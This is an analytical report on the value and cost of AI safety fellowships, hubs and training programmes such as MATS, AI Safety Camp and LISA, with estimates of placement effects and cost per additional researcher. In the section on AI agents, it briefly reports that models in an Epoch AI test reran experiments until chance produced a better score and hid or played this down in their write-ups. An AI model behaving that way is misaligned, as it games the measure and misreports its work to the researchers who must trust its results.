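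However, four fellows working for twelve weeks do 48 weeks of full-time work, about as much as one employee does in a year. If the mentor could instead have hired a research assistant who needed the same amount of supervision, and the two would have finished one paper, the fellowship added a third of a paper. The fellowship's estimated contribution is therefore 1.2 or 0.3 papers, depending on what the mentor would have done without the fellows.

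Which of these is closer to the truth depends on the mentor. Kidd believes that training and mentorship limit the field more than money does, and that safety organisations struggle to grow even with extra funding. A mentor in a small non-profit or a university may have no budget for an assistant, while a fellow arrives with a stipend, a computing budget and a research manager that someone else pays for. Anthropic could more easily have hired someone, but its mentors may prefer fellows because a four-month fellowship is a cheap way to try out a researcher. That benefits the company but adds less research.

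Mentors may also gain lasting skills. Kidd reports that several MATS mentors, including the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, credit the programme with helping them learn to lead research. Kidd thinks the field's main shortage is of good research leaders, and told Arb that it was a mistake to leave this benefit out. Holton replied that including it would require a model of how mentors and students affect each other's work, and that Arb had treated effects it could not measure as negligible to be cautious. That choice is reasonable for the camp, but it could miss a large part of MATS's effect.

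AI Safety Camp, by contrast, accepts less experienced people as project leads, so it takes less time from the field's best-known researchers and can run many more projects. Linsefors acknowledged the drawback that some leads are learning as they go, along with everyone else.

### Whose name goes on the paper?

Affiliations don't help much in dividing the credit for a paper. Authors normally list an employer or university, sometimes a fellowship, and seldom the office where they worked. Hobbhahn's camp survey, for example, had three authors, including its supervisor, Beth Barnes. AI Safety Camp's organisers count it among the camp's important publications, but someone counting by university could credit it to Tübingen, where Hobbhahn was a doctoral student.

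One way to avoid counting papers twice is to split credit for each paper equally among its authors. Fellows had 19 of the 56 author credits on the ten papers MATS listed for October 2026, so MATS would get roughly 3.4 papers instead of ten. Different organisations' totals would then add up correctly, but this method would undervalue the fellows, who were first authors on most of these papers. It also doesn't show which papers would have existed without MATS.

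### What can a hub take credit for?

A hub's share of the credit is even harder to identify, because most of the people in its office have their own employer, salary and project. Besides its member organisations, LISA has hosted researchers affiliated with Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial College London and Anthropic. LISA can list everything they write while they are there, though most of them would have been writing papers somewhere else.

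The fellowships in the building have lists too. If a fellow at LASR Labs publishes a paper and then gets a job at Apollo, another of LISA's tenants, both LASR and LISA can count the paper and the job. LISA might deserve part of the credit if the fellow met the future employer over lunch. One MATS alumnus said that MATS had led to membership of the LISA office, which had led to many other connections. Either MATS or LISA could count those connections.

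The same donor often funds a hub, its tenants and the programmes that send fellows there. Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants funded LISA's first six months, and Open Philanthropy also supported LISA's tenant Apollo and MATS, which sent its fellows to work there. In Berkeley, Open Philanthropy gave Constellation $3 million for office space in June 2023. It later gave $16.75 million for research, workshops, residencies and fellowships as well as running costs, according to its *Constellation programmatic activities and operating expenses*. Even a precise measure of Constellation's total output would therefore not show how much the office contributed.

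Constellation's *Advancing AI safety collaboration, talent, and insight* mentions that visitors pay fees for workspace. An organisation's willingness to pay is normally good evidence that it finds the office useful, but the evidence is weaker when the organisation and Constellation get much of their money from the same donor, who may like them to share a building.

### What the hubs have published

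Neither hub appears to have published an impact report that separates the effect of its office from the work of the people in it. Constellation gives a placement rate for Astra, but Astra is a fellowship that also provides mentors and a stipend, so the rate doesn't isolate the effect of the office. Constellation says in a job advertisement, *Talent Mobilization Program Manager*, that it believes it hosts "the strongest and highest-output network of AI safety researchers in the world". That may be true, but we would expect an office that admits many of the field's strongest teams to have such a network even if the office didn't raise their output.

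When LISA asked for money on Manifund, it listed five papers by authors who worked mainly from its office, including *The Reversal Curse*, which found that language models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn that "B is A". It also said that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute had hired some of its residents.

The five listed papers are weak evidence of LISA's effect. LISA opened in September 2023 and all five were public by early October, so the authors must have done most of the work before it opened. Some of them may already have shared an office in London, where MATS ran a programme before LISA existed, and may have benefited from working side by side, but that benefit would have come from the earlier arrangement.

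The rest of LISA's evidence is mainly testimonials. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, Henry Sleight writes on behalf of a MATS extension cohort that it "would not have been possible without LISA". He adds that fellows said they were more productive in the office, that one accepted a job with a member organisation, and that several began projects with LISA members they had not worked closely with before. The new projects are the most useful evidence, because we would expect them from a shared office but not from a private one.

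Sleight also sat on LISA's advisory board, as did Hobbhahn, whose company was a tenant. Kidd co-founded LISA and sits on its board while running MATS. The people vouching for LISA therefore had ties to it, which is common in a small field and does not make their testimonials false.

LISA said it would routinely evaluate its residents' impact to make sure it was still the best place to support their work. To claim an effect, it would have to show what changed when people moved in. A list of joint projects between people from different organisations who met at the hub would be a start, but LISA would also have to ask what each person had put aside to take part. It would also need to know where its residents would otherwise have worked. Someone who would have worked alone in a bedroom could gain much more from LISA than Apollo, which could have rented its own office.

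A hub can be worth funding even if its effect on output is too small to detect easily. LISA's most basic plan cost $1.22 million a year for 120 researchers, or about $10,000 each. Arb estimated that funding an independent researcher costs roughly $80,000 a year. If that researcher would otherwise have worked at home at no extra cost, LISA has to raise their output by about 12.5% to be as good a use of money as hiring more researchers. If they would otherwise have rented a desk for $6,000, LISA costs only $4,000 more, so a 5% increase is enough. For a team that writes ten papers a year, a 5% increase is one extra paper every two years.

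## Does the field gain when more junior researchers are trained?

The field gains less than placement rates suggest, because a fellow who gets a job may only have displaced an equally good applicant. By 2026, many able people were competing for junior research posts, while employers struggled to find people who could supervise others, run projects or work without much guidance. AI agents can now do much of the coding and experimenting that junior researchers used to do, which probably makes good judgement scarcer still.

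### The replacement argument

Laura Thomas-Walters, who audited 17 talent programmes in 2026, argues that a placement makes the field grow only if the person would not otherwise have got there and nobody equally good would otherwise have filled the post. Surveys of alumni and comparisons with near-miss applicants address only the first condition. Evidence on the second has to come from employers, and none of the 17 programmes had published any. The closest evidence she found was from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, which noted that 15 of its headhunting placements involved candidates the employer had not otherwise been considering.

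Suppose a fellowship places 80 alumni in AI safety jobs, 24 of whom would not have entered the field without it. If equally good applicants would otherwise have taken two thirds of those 24 jobs, the field has gained 8 researchers, a tenth of the number placed.

The gain also depends on what the losing applicant does next. Suppose a fellow would do 100 hours of useful research and the runner-up would have done 90. If the runner-up leaves the field, the field gains 10 hours. If the runner-up takes another job that would have stayed empty, the field gains 100. The replacement argument is therefore strongest when posts are few and qualified applicants are plentiful.

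People who meet one of the two conditions tend not to meet the other. An exceptional researcher is hard to replace but would probably have found a way into the field anyway. Someone who only just got into a programme may owe their career to it, but many others could do the same job. An ML4Good organiser wrote that its bootcamps are mostly for the best three of about 15 participants, who often have more impact than the other twelve combined. A programme does well on both conditions only if it finds exceptional people who would otherwise have gone into other fields.

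### What a fellowship could add anyway

Even if an equally good person would have got the job eventually, the employer might have spent months looking. Filling a post four months sooner adds four months of work. This benefit is small for jobs that already attract plenty of good applicants and larger for jobs that employers repeatedly fail to fill.

Fellowships also help employers screen candidates. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. They said the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with them, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had. Ordinary academic references helped little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A fellowship can supply that better evidence, and Thomas-Walters agreed that this would be valuable even if the programme changed nobody's career.

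Assessing junior researchers may not require a full fellowship, though. Some of Teichman's interviewees wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. Others thought even three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

The replacement argument applies least to new organisations, because their founders create posts that nobody else would have filled. But new organisations need donors and experienced staff, and may take both from existing ones. Weronika Żurek reviewed writing on hiring in the field and found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. She guessed that a few tens of organisations start each year, and that perhaps only a few of them have much impact.

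### What employers say they lack

Teichman's main finding was a shortage of senior people who can supervise. Each can mentor only a limited number of juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so organisations turn promising people away even when they have the money to pay them. These organisations prefer someone who can set a research direction and contribute at once. Some larger organisations instead had room for more staff but no permission to hire them. At AI companies, the engineers who build safety measures into products mostly come from the existing workforce, which makes those jobs hard for fellows to get.

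The interviews recorded impressions, and only a few covered governance. MATS had an interest in the results, since its report described fellowships as crucial hiring pipelines and invited donations. When a reader asked how well a similar 2024 MATS study had held up, MATS had not formally checked. Still, the main finding runs against that interest, because it implies that employers cannot absorb many of the people fellowships train.

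In her review from late April 2026, Żurek reached much the same conclusion about researchers. She also reported shortages of research managers, senior operations staff, security specialists and grantmakers, of whom there were only 30 to 60 in AI safety worldwide. Żurek drew heavily on posts by MATS, including Teichman's, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. She had also worked in the field for only four months.

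Żurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026. Kairos uses the same figure. Its list of about 20 programmes includes SPAR and AI Safety Camp, so many of these people study or work elsewhere and may not want a full-time job yet. Kairos estimates that the field already has a few thousand researchers. If it has 3,000, and a third of 2,250 graduates look for research jobs within the year, the field would have to grow by 25% to employ those 750 people.

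Kairos changed its strategy in February 2026. In April, it argued in a joint announcement with Constellation that the field's tightest constraint had shifted from researchers to generalists, such as programme managers, chiefs of staff and founders. Employers had told them that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. A non-research vacancy might attract hundreds of applications, but at most five from people who met the core requirements. Kairos counted about seven fellowships for people outside research, which together take around 300 fellows a year.

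These figures are based partly on anecdotes from employers Kairos did not name, and the announcement also advertised a new residency for generalists. But Kairos runs the largest research mentoring programme, so it had little to gain from saying that additional researchers now bring smaller returns, especially outside the top 10%. It has since taken over a series of career workshops and planned an incubator for new projects, with $50 million from Coefficient Giving to pay for the expansion. It is also still expanding SPAR, which is easier to justify if SPAR finds more people in the top 10%, or if the research managers Kairos plans to hire for it take some pressure off mentors.

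The shortage of generalists may not be a reason to train juniors either. Kairos thinks generalists need a detailed understanding of AI safety, but several participants in a separate discussion said that a competent senior professional could learn enough about the field in weeks, while professional judgement takes years. If they are right, recruiting experienced people from other fields would be quicker than training juniors.

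### Why MATS turns mentors away

MATS rejects most of the people who volunteer to mentor, which is surprising if supervisors are so scarce. According to Filan's *MATS mentor selection*, 87 people applied to mentor in winter 2024–25 and asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS expected to have 80, and 115 people applied for the following summer. Kidd later reported that the acceptance rate for mentors had fallen from 100% in summer 2022 to 27% for winter 2026.

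One explanation is that many people are willing to mentor, but fewer are good at it or work on questions MATS wants to support. Twelve advisers from research organisations, AI companies, think tanks and funders rated the mentor applicants from 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7, and chose some rated between 5 and 7 to keep a range of subjects.

| Track, winter 2024–25 | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Share |
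|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% |

MATS was about half as likely to accept interpretability researchers as supervisors as it was to accept people working on oversight and control. It had wanted fewer interpretability projects since the previous winter, so it may have rejected some capable supervisors because of their subject.

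The 223 places also reflect what mentors hoped for when they applied, before they had to commit. Some accepted mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them. MATS then gave more fellows to other mentors and added mentors from its waiting list, but still had only 77 fellows. The supply of mentors MATS wanted was therefore much closer to the number of places than the applications suggest.

Mentoring a fellow is also a smaller commitment than managing an employee. MATS covers the costs and asks mentors for a few hours a week over three months. An employer has to fund a salary and find someone to take responsibility for the new person for years. A researcher might be willing to take two fellows, though their own work would suffer somewhat, even when their organisation has nobody free to manage another junior hire.

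Both accounts can therefore be true. Together they imply that expanding fellowships could shift the competition from fellowship places to jobs, because more fellows would be applying for jobs whose number depends on how many managers employers have. Fellowships would relieve the shortage of managers only if enough fellows soon became able to work alone or supervise others.

### The kind of researcher MATS trains

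MATS sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly within an established line of research, Connectors start new lines, and Amplifiers manage people and projects. Teichman's interviewees mostly wanted Iterators for current technical research, but a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily experimenting.

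Kidd says that MATS mainly finds, trains and places Iterators. A critic who hires for Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, thought the typical fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts, and said that half of recent fellows could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd disagreed, saying that mentors' ratings and coding scores had consistently risen, but MATS's unsigned analysis shows steady ratings. Neither ratings nor coding scores are strong evidence of whether someone understands the larger problem.

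Kidd agreed that mentors increasingly choose fellows for their ability to carry out research, but argued that fellows can learn strategy and research taste on the job. A MATS mentor found most of the projects at a recent poster session rather shallow. The mentor blamed incentives, since a fellow who spends three months thinking has little to show an employer, even if the mentor would prefer that. If AI agents become better at running experiments, fellows chosen for that skill will be the easiest to replace.

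### What AI agents can do

An AI agent is a language model that works through a long task by itself, for example by writing code, running it and deciding what to try next. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose and interpret experiments. The tested model wrote no code itself but described each experiment to a second model, which coded it, ran it and reported back. The study compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight tasks, such as selecting training data. The experts used the same coding model but had no AI help in choosing experiments.

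Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempt on each task and was, on average, 2.3 times as efficient in computing time (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The $15,000 stipend MATS paid in summer 2026 would cover about 53 runs. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, roughly the length of a MATS programme. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling relative to the experts every 14.6 months.

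These tasks suit a machine because each has a clear question and a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The models also made mistakes that the best humans avoided. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. No submission from the models or the experts contained a truly new idea.

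Agents do worse when they also have to find the idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips. The better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and hid or played this down in their write-ups. Researchers had to check every result.

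*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* summarises two similar case studies. Agents spent six days on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors then judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on tasks from Epoch's own work.

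The most relevant test for AI safety is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which Hasan Baig worked on as an Anthropic fellow with two of the company's researchers. It used 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers about which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert and 50% for guessing. But the human estimate is for experienced researchers, and a new fellow might score no better than the model. In that case, a mentor short of time would have little reason to ask the fellow instead.

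### Do agents make junior researchers more or less useful?

Teichman's interviewees expected demand to fall within two to five years for junior people who mainly carry out technical work. They said experienced engineers notice when an agent's code is badly designed and correct it, while juniors often accept it and build something others later have to rewrite.

Studies of software engineers offer some support. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that junior engineers at Microsoft were less likely than mid-level colleagues to try one such agent, and senior engineers more likely. One developer doubted that juniors could use the tools as well, because they "don't know what they don't know". In *From Junior to Senior* (2026), a study with 20 participants, senior engineers gave agents small pieces of work they could review, and were more consistently confident in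 judging the results. But juniors did much the same with code they already knew. These results concern habits and confidence, not the quality of the engineers' work.

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) summarises older experiments in which, by contrast, beginners gained most from AI help. Customer-support staff, for instance, became 14–15% more productive on average, while novices became 34% more productive. But all of these studies tested tools that complete a line of code or answer a question, and a novice can copy a good answer more easily than they can supervise an agent for a day.

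Better AI agents seem to make the people who use them faster. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and asked them to speed up a training script. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. The newer model may have done more of the work, so this result does not show how much the people contributed.

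METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. The estimates also come from a company with many experienced researchers, who may get more from agents than a fellow would.

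Such findings go out of date quickly. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 20% in early 2025. Its next experiment became unreliable, mainly because many developers would no longer take part if they had to do some of the work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

Whether AI agents make a fellow more or less valuable depends on how much judgement the fellow has. Suppose a project takes 480 hours, the length of a twelve-week fellowship, with 24 spent on judgement, such as choosing experiments and deciding which results to trust, and 456 on carrying out the work. Without agents, a fellow finishes one project, whether the judgement is their own or a mentor's. If agents cut the 456 hours to 96, a fellow with good judgement can finish a project in 120 hours, or four during the fellowship. A fellow who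 needs a mentor for all the judgement still finishes only one, because the mentor gives two hours a week and one project uses all 24 hours.

On these assumptions, agents make the shortage of supervisors worse. A mentor may do better giving routine work directly to an agent than to a fellow who passes the agent's results back for checking. But a fellow who can catch the kind of misleading result that Epoch found becomes much more useful, because somebody has to check agents' work and senior researchers have little time to do it.

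Some of this judgement is teachable. A mentor could explain in an afternoon why researchers should measure the variation between identical runs before believing an improvement. Choosing a problem worth months of work is harder to teach, and most researchers have learned it partly by doing the routine work that agents are taking over. If employers stop hiring people for that work, fellowships could become one of the few places to get that practice. That would be a good reason to fund them if a fellow can become an independent researcher in a year or two. But if it takes five years or more, and Kidd is right that AI will reach human level within a few years, most of today's fellows would finish learning too late to relieve the shortage.

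## What does an additional researcher cost?

An additional researcher is someone who would not work in the field without the programme. For MATS, each one might cost anywhere from about $80,000 to more than $800,000, depending on how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. Nobody has measured that number. The main published estimates for AI Safety Camp are lower, at $12,000 to $30,000, but someone who has finished a part-time camp may still need years of training.

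The formula is:

cost per additional researcher = cost per fellow ÷ (placement rate with the programme − placement rate without it)

If a programme spends $50,000 on each of 100 fellows and 80 of them then work in AI safety, it has spent $5 million, or $62,500 per researcher. But this figure assumes that none of the 80 would have worked in AI safety without the programme.

| Fellows who would have entered anyway | Additional researchers per 100 fellows | Cost of each |
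|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 | $100,000 |
| 60% | 20 | $250,000 |
| 75% | 5 | $1,000,000 |

The cost rises fastest when the two rates are close. It is $500,000 at 70% and $1 million at 75%. The formula also assumes that additional researchers don't displace equally good applicants. If two thirds of them do, as in the previous section's example, every figure in the last column triples.

Athey and Palikot (2022) studied a programme in Poland in which experienced technology workers mentored women who wanted to enter the industry. It had more applicants than places, so the researchers admitted people at random, which let them measure how many would have found jobs without it. Among applicants who weren't mentored, 29% found a technology job within four months. The researchers also tested a programme that helped women build a portfolio for about $15 each. At that price, raising the placement rate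 by one percentage point would cost $1,500 per additional job. A residential fellowship costs thousands of times as much per person, so it needs a far larger effect.

### What MATS spends on a fellow

When raising money for 2026, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. The summer 2026 stipend and computing budget total $27,000, which would leave $13,800 for housing, meals, travel, a desk and staff time. In autumn, MATS offered a stipend and computing budget of about $30,000 over ten weeks. The summer stipend is just over a third of Kidd's figure, which weakens Hazell's case for fellowships, since it rested partly on three months' salary being cheap.

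Kidd's figure is a marginal cost, so it should leave out expenses that MATS would have with or without one more fellow, such as its directors' salaries. It probably leaves out the extension too. The cash donations that MATS lists for 2025 add up to $20.9 million, though MATS may have saved some of the money. That is about $104,000 each for 200 fellows, or $70,000 each for 300, which is closer to the number MATS planned to support in 2026. MATS's 2024 tax filing shows spending of $2.9 million, according to *MATS RESEARCH INC* on the charity-data site Impala, but this understates the programme's cost because other organisations paid for part of it that year.

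The cost of the extension could explain much of the gap between $40,800 and the higher figures. A grant record copied by Longterm Wiki lists $709,567 for up to ten mentors and scholars to continue their research, or at least $71,000 each. If three quarters of fellows continue at that cost, the average cost per fellow rises from $40,800 to about $94,000.

| Fellows who would have entered anyway | At $40,800 per fellow | At $94,000 per fellow |
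|---|---|---|
| 30% | $82,000 | $188,000 |
| 60% | $204,000 | $470,000 |
| 75% | $816,000 | $1,880,000 |

The middle column is the better guide to the cost of training someone. Fellows on the extension mostly do research, and $71,000 is close to the cost of funding an independent researcher for a year, so not all of it should be counted as a training cost.

Neither column includes the time of the mentors, who are unpaid. If a mentor spends about 34 hours on each fellow, including selection, as estimated earlier, that time would cost about $5,000 per fellow at a company salary of $300,000. About a fifth of the people in Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* had done at least two fellowships, so the cost of training them is spread across several budgets.

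### Cheaper programmes

Arb Research estimated that AI Safety Camp could run for about 100 people on $60,000 to $300,000, and that 5–10% of them would become researchers because of it. The cost per additional researcher would then range from $6,000 (the lowest budget and 10% conversion) to $60,000 (the highest budget and 5% conversion). Arb's middle estimates are $12,000 (the lowest budget and 5%) and $30,000 (the highest budget and 10%).

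Arb's range is too narrow, because Arb traced only 101 people. A conversion rate of 4–15% would also fit its data, and the cost could then be from $4,000 to $75,000. On Arb's most pessimistic reading of its survey, only 1.6% of participants changed direction, which raises the cost to between $37,500 and $187,500.

The camp's new researchers are also at an early stage. For example, the alumnus who went on to two rounds of MATS had funding for about 20 months of independent research. At Arb's figure of $80,000 a year for a working researcher, those months alone would cost $137,000. The camp may have been essential, but it accounted for a small part of the total cost.

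Arb compared the camp with grants that pay people to build their skills, which average $53,000 a year. Even when Arb assumed that every such grant creates a researcher who would not otherwise have entered the field, the camp looked cheaper. But Arb acknowledged that the two are hard to compare, because someone who has studied full-time for a year should be further along than someone who has finished a part-time project.

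The same problem affects comparisons with MATS. One participant in a discussion of the camp's funding guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper. That is reasonable per participant, since MATS spends $40,800 on each fellow, between 14 and 68 times what the camp spends on each person. But even if every MATS fellow owed their career to the programme, an additional researcher would cost $40,800, which is more than Arb's middle estimates for the camp. The case for MATS therefore has to be that its researchers are better or start doing useful work sooner.

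Courses and bootcamps are cheap too. BlueDot Impact spent £150,000 on its 2022 alignment course, or roughly £440 for each of the 342 participants. Twenty alumni who had not planned to enter the field are now in it, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be without the course. If the course made the difference for all 20, each cost about £7,500, and if it did so for only 11, each cost about £14,000. The same spending also helped another 85 alumni. ML4Good's bootcamps cost an average of about €30,000, mostly for staff, and take around 20 people, which is about €1,500 per participant. An additional researcher costs about €30,000 if each bootcamp changes one career and €10,000 if it changes three. ML4Good has published its own full cost per outcome, but it had no comparison group, so its figure does not establish which estimate is more accurate.

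### Counting years of research

Cost per researcher counts someone who stays for a year the same as someone who stays for a career. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and training non-profit, tried to correct this in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year, which is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). The model scales other work up or down, so that a professor, for instance, counts as ten scientists and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of one.

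In its simplest example, a $200,000 programme gets ten undergraduates interested in a relevant topic. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a scientist and would then work for 58 years, which gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years per student. The programme therefore adds 11.6 research years, or 58 per $1 million.

The full model also adjusts for ability, the relevance of the research, productivity, people leaving AI, and time. In the model, research done next year is worth 20% less than research done today, because people who enter a new subfield early have more influence on it.

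| Use of the money | Research years per $1 million before adjusting for productivity, departures and time | After |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a ten-day programme for school students | 340 | 4.7 |
| A summer course for undergraduates | 1,000 | 19 |
| A university student group | 2,800 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | 18,000 | 340 |
| Paying a scientist for one year | – | 170 |
| Paying a doctoral student for five years | – | 35 |

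The last three adjustments cut the estimates for student programmes by a factor of 20 to 70, because most of their benefits are years away. The discount rate also affects the ranking, with the student group first at a very high rate and joint last at a very low one. Some people would choose a low rate, or even a negative one, because they think the most valuable safety research will need models that don't exist yet.

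The final rows depend heavily on guesses about people. The Center for AI Safety assumes that the scientist costs $500,000 a year, has ten times the average ability and switches from irrelevant work to a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. One year of the scientist's work therefore counts as 84 research years. A scientist of average ability would produce 8.4 research years, or 17 per $1 million, and would rank below the summer course. The Center calls its assumptions first-pass guesses.

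One of the Arb study's authors tried putting AI Safety Camp into the same unit. If a new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten adjusted years of work, $1 million buys 333 research years. A commenter thought this much too optimistic, so the author revised it. At a discount of 20% a year, ten years of work are worth about 4.5 years of work today. The author also assumed that only half of the new researchers would become scientists and ignored the contribution of the rest:

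333 × 0.45 × 0.5 ≈ 75

A three-year delay before they start would halve this again, to about 38. That is not directly comparable with the 35 for a doctoral student, because the student's figure includes the same tenfold bonuses as the scientist's, while the camp's assumes average researchers working on ordinary topics. If the camp's alumni also worked on topics ten times as relevant, its figure would be 380.

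### What else a funder could buy

| Option | Price | What $1 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| MATS place | $40,800 | 24 fellows |
| Grant to build skills | $53,000 a year | 19 years of training |
| Independent researcher | $80,000 a year | 12.5 years of research |
| Doctorate | $250,000 for five years | 4 doctorates |
| Technical researcher at a private organisation | $200,000–300,000 a year, before shares | 3–5 years of research |

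A direct grant is the closest alternative to a fellowship. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants over 16 months (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). The average grant, about $37,000, was slightly less than the cost of a MATS place, though the grants were for many purposes. Linda Linsefors of AI Safety Camp thought that giving someone the money plus everything MATS provides was simply better than giving them the money alone. She was less sure how MATS compared with funding researchers who live somewhere cheaper than London or the San Francisco Bay Area. A grant makes more sense for someone who already has a good supervisor.

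Whether any training is worth the money depends on who pays the researcher afterwards. If a fellow joins an AI company or a government institute, the donor pays nothing for the rest of that person's career. An additional researcher from MATS costs $204,000 if 60% of fellows would have entered the field anyway. If the donor also pays five years of salary at $80,000 a year, the total is $604,000, compared with $400,000 for someone already qualified. The new researcher would have to be about 50% more productive to be the better choice, unless the donor had run out of qualified people to fund. Running out seems unlikely for junior posts, because many research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants.

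Paying for an experienced supervisor may do more to relieve the shortage of supervisors. If a $300,000 salary lets an organisation manage four junior researchers it would otherwise have turned away, supervision costs $75,000 a year per researcher. But hiring the supervisor away from another safety organisation just moves the shortage to that organisation.

Fellowships look more cost-effective if they save time. Suppose 80% of MATS fellows enter the field, and all of those would have entered anyway, but six months later. The programme then adds no researchers, but each fellow's place adds an average of 0.4 years of work, at a cost of $102,000 per added year. That is not far above the $80,000 for an independent researcher.

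A blogger asked people with experience in AI alignment, especially grantmaking, what they would pay for one more researcher from a programme like MATS. The 50 usable answers in *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* had a median of $125,000 but varied widely. At Kidd's cost of $40,800 per fellow, MATS would have to raise its fellows' placement rate by 33 percentage points to be worth that price, which is one additional researcher for every three fellows. The price may well have risen since, because donors now have much more money to spend.

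Unlike an employer of MATS graduates, a donor cares about the effect of funding one more place. Someone from MATS pointed out in the comments that the survey's rounded figure of $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding a fellow at the time. A reader objected that the survey had asked about a typical graduate, whereas an extra place would go to someone weaker. The MATS commenter replied that mentors want different people and seldom compete for the same ones, and that an extra place can let MATS take on another mentor.

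### A few exceptional fellows

All these averages could be misleading if a handful of people do most of the valuable work. A reader commenting on the survey guessed that even among researchers who fit the same description of "exceptional", the best might have 10,000 times the impact of the worst. That is only a guess, but a much smaller difference would still make the averages misleading.

Suppose a cohort of 100 fellows costs $4.08 million. Over their careers, 99 of them would each do one unit of useful work, and one exceptional fellow would do 100. One fellow in five, whatever their ability, enters the field only because of the programme. In four cohorts out of five, the exceptional fellow would have entered the field anyway, so the programme adds about 20 units of work at $206,000 each. In the fifth cohort, it adds about 120 units at $34,000 each. Over many cohorts, the programme costs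 $103,000 per unit, but an evaluator who studied only one or two would probably conclude that it costs twice as much.

This helps a programme little if, as Thomas-Walters suspects, exceptional people rarely need it. If the chance that the programme is decisive for them is one in fifty rather than one in five, the long-run cost rises to $187,000 per unit, almost as high as with no exceptional fellows at all.

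But even if every exceptional fellow would have entered the field anyway, a programme can help by getting them started sooner. If their work matters for five years, starting six months earlier adds a tenth to its value, or 10 units in this example. That is half as much as the programme gets from all the ordinary researchers it adds, and it brings the cost down to $137,000 per unit.

The same arithmetic applies to harm. If one exceptional fellow later speeds up the development of dangerous AI capabilities and does 100 units of damage, that outweighs the 20 units of benefit the programme gains from everyone else. The cost per researcher does not account for this damage.

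## What study would measure the effect?

The most practical study would pool applicants from several programmes and use public career records to compare those who got a place with those who narrowly missed one. A lottery among borderline applicants would give more trustworthy results, but programmes would have to plan it in advance. A regression discontinuity, which looks for a jump in outcomes at an admission cutoff, needs more applicants near the cutoff than any one fellowship has.

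A programme might make 120 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list, which is close to MATS's numbers for summer 2026. Laura Thomas-Walters proposed a study of this kind after auditing 17 programmes. Her main measure would be how many people work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision.

### Tracing people who just missed a place

The evaluator starts with the two lists as they stood when the first offers went out. Eighteen months later, a researcher looks up all 183 people on LinkedIn, employers' staff pages and publication lists, then compares the share of people on each list who work in AI safety.

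Everyone stays in their original group, including people who turn down an offer and people who later come off the waiting list. Those who decline may have found something better, so dropping them would distort the comparison. Keeping them makes the measured gap between the groups smaller. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, 108 of the 126 people offered places for summer 2026 accepted. At that rate, a programme that raised its fellows' chances by 20 percentage points would show a gap of about 17 points, or less if people from the waiting list filled the empty places.

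Public records are a better source than a survey, because rejected applicants have little reason to reply. When Future Academy, a training programme linked to effective altruism, surveyed its 30 best rejected applicants, only 14 responded. But records have gaps too. If the researcher could not find 10 of the 63 people on the waiting list, and 35 of the other 53 worked in AI safety, the rate would be 66% among those found but could be anywhere from 56% to 71% for all 63. Fellows are easier to find because programmes keep in touch with them.

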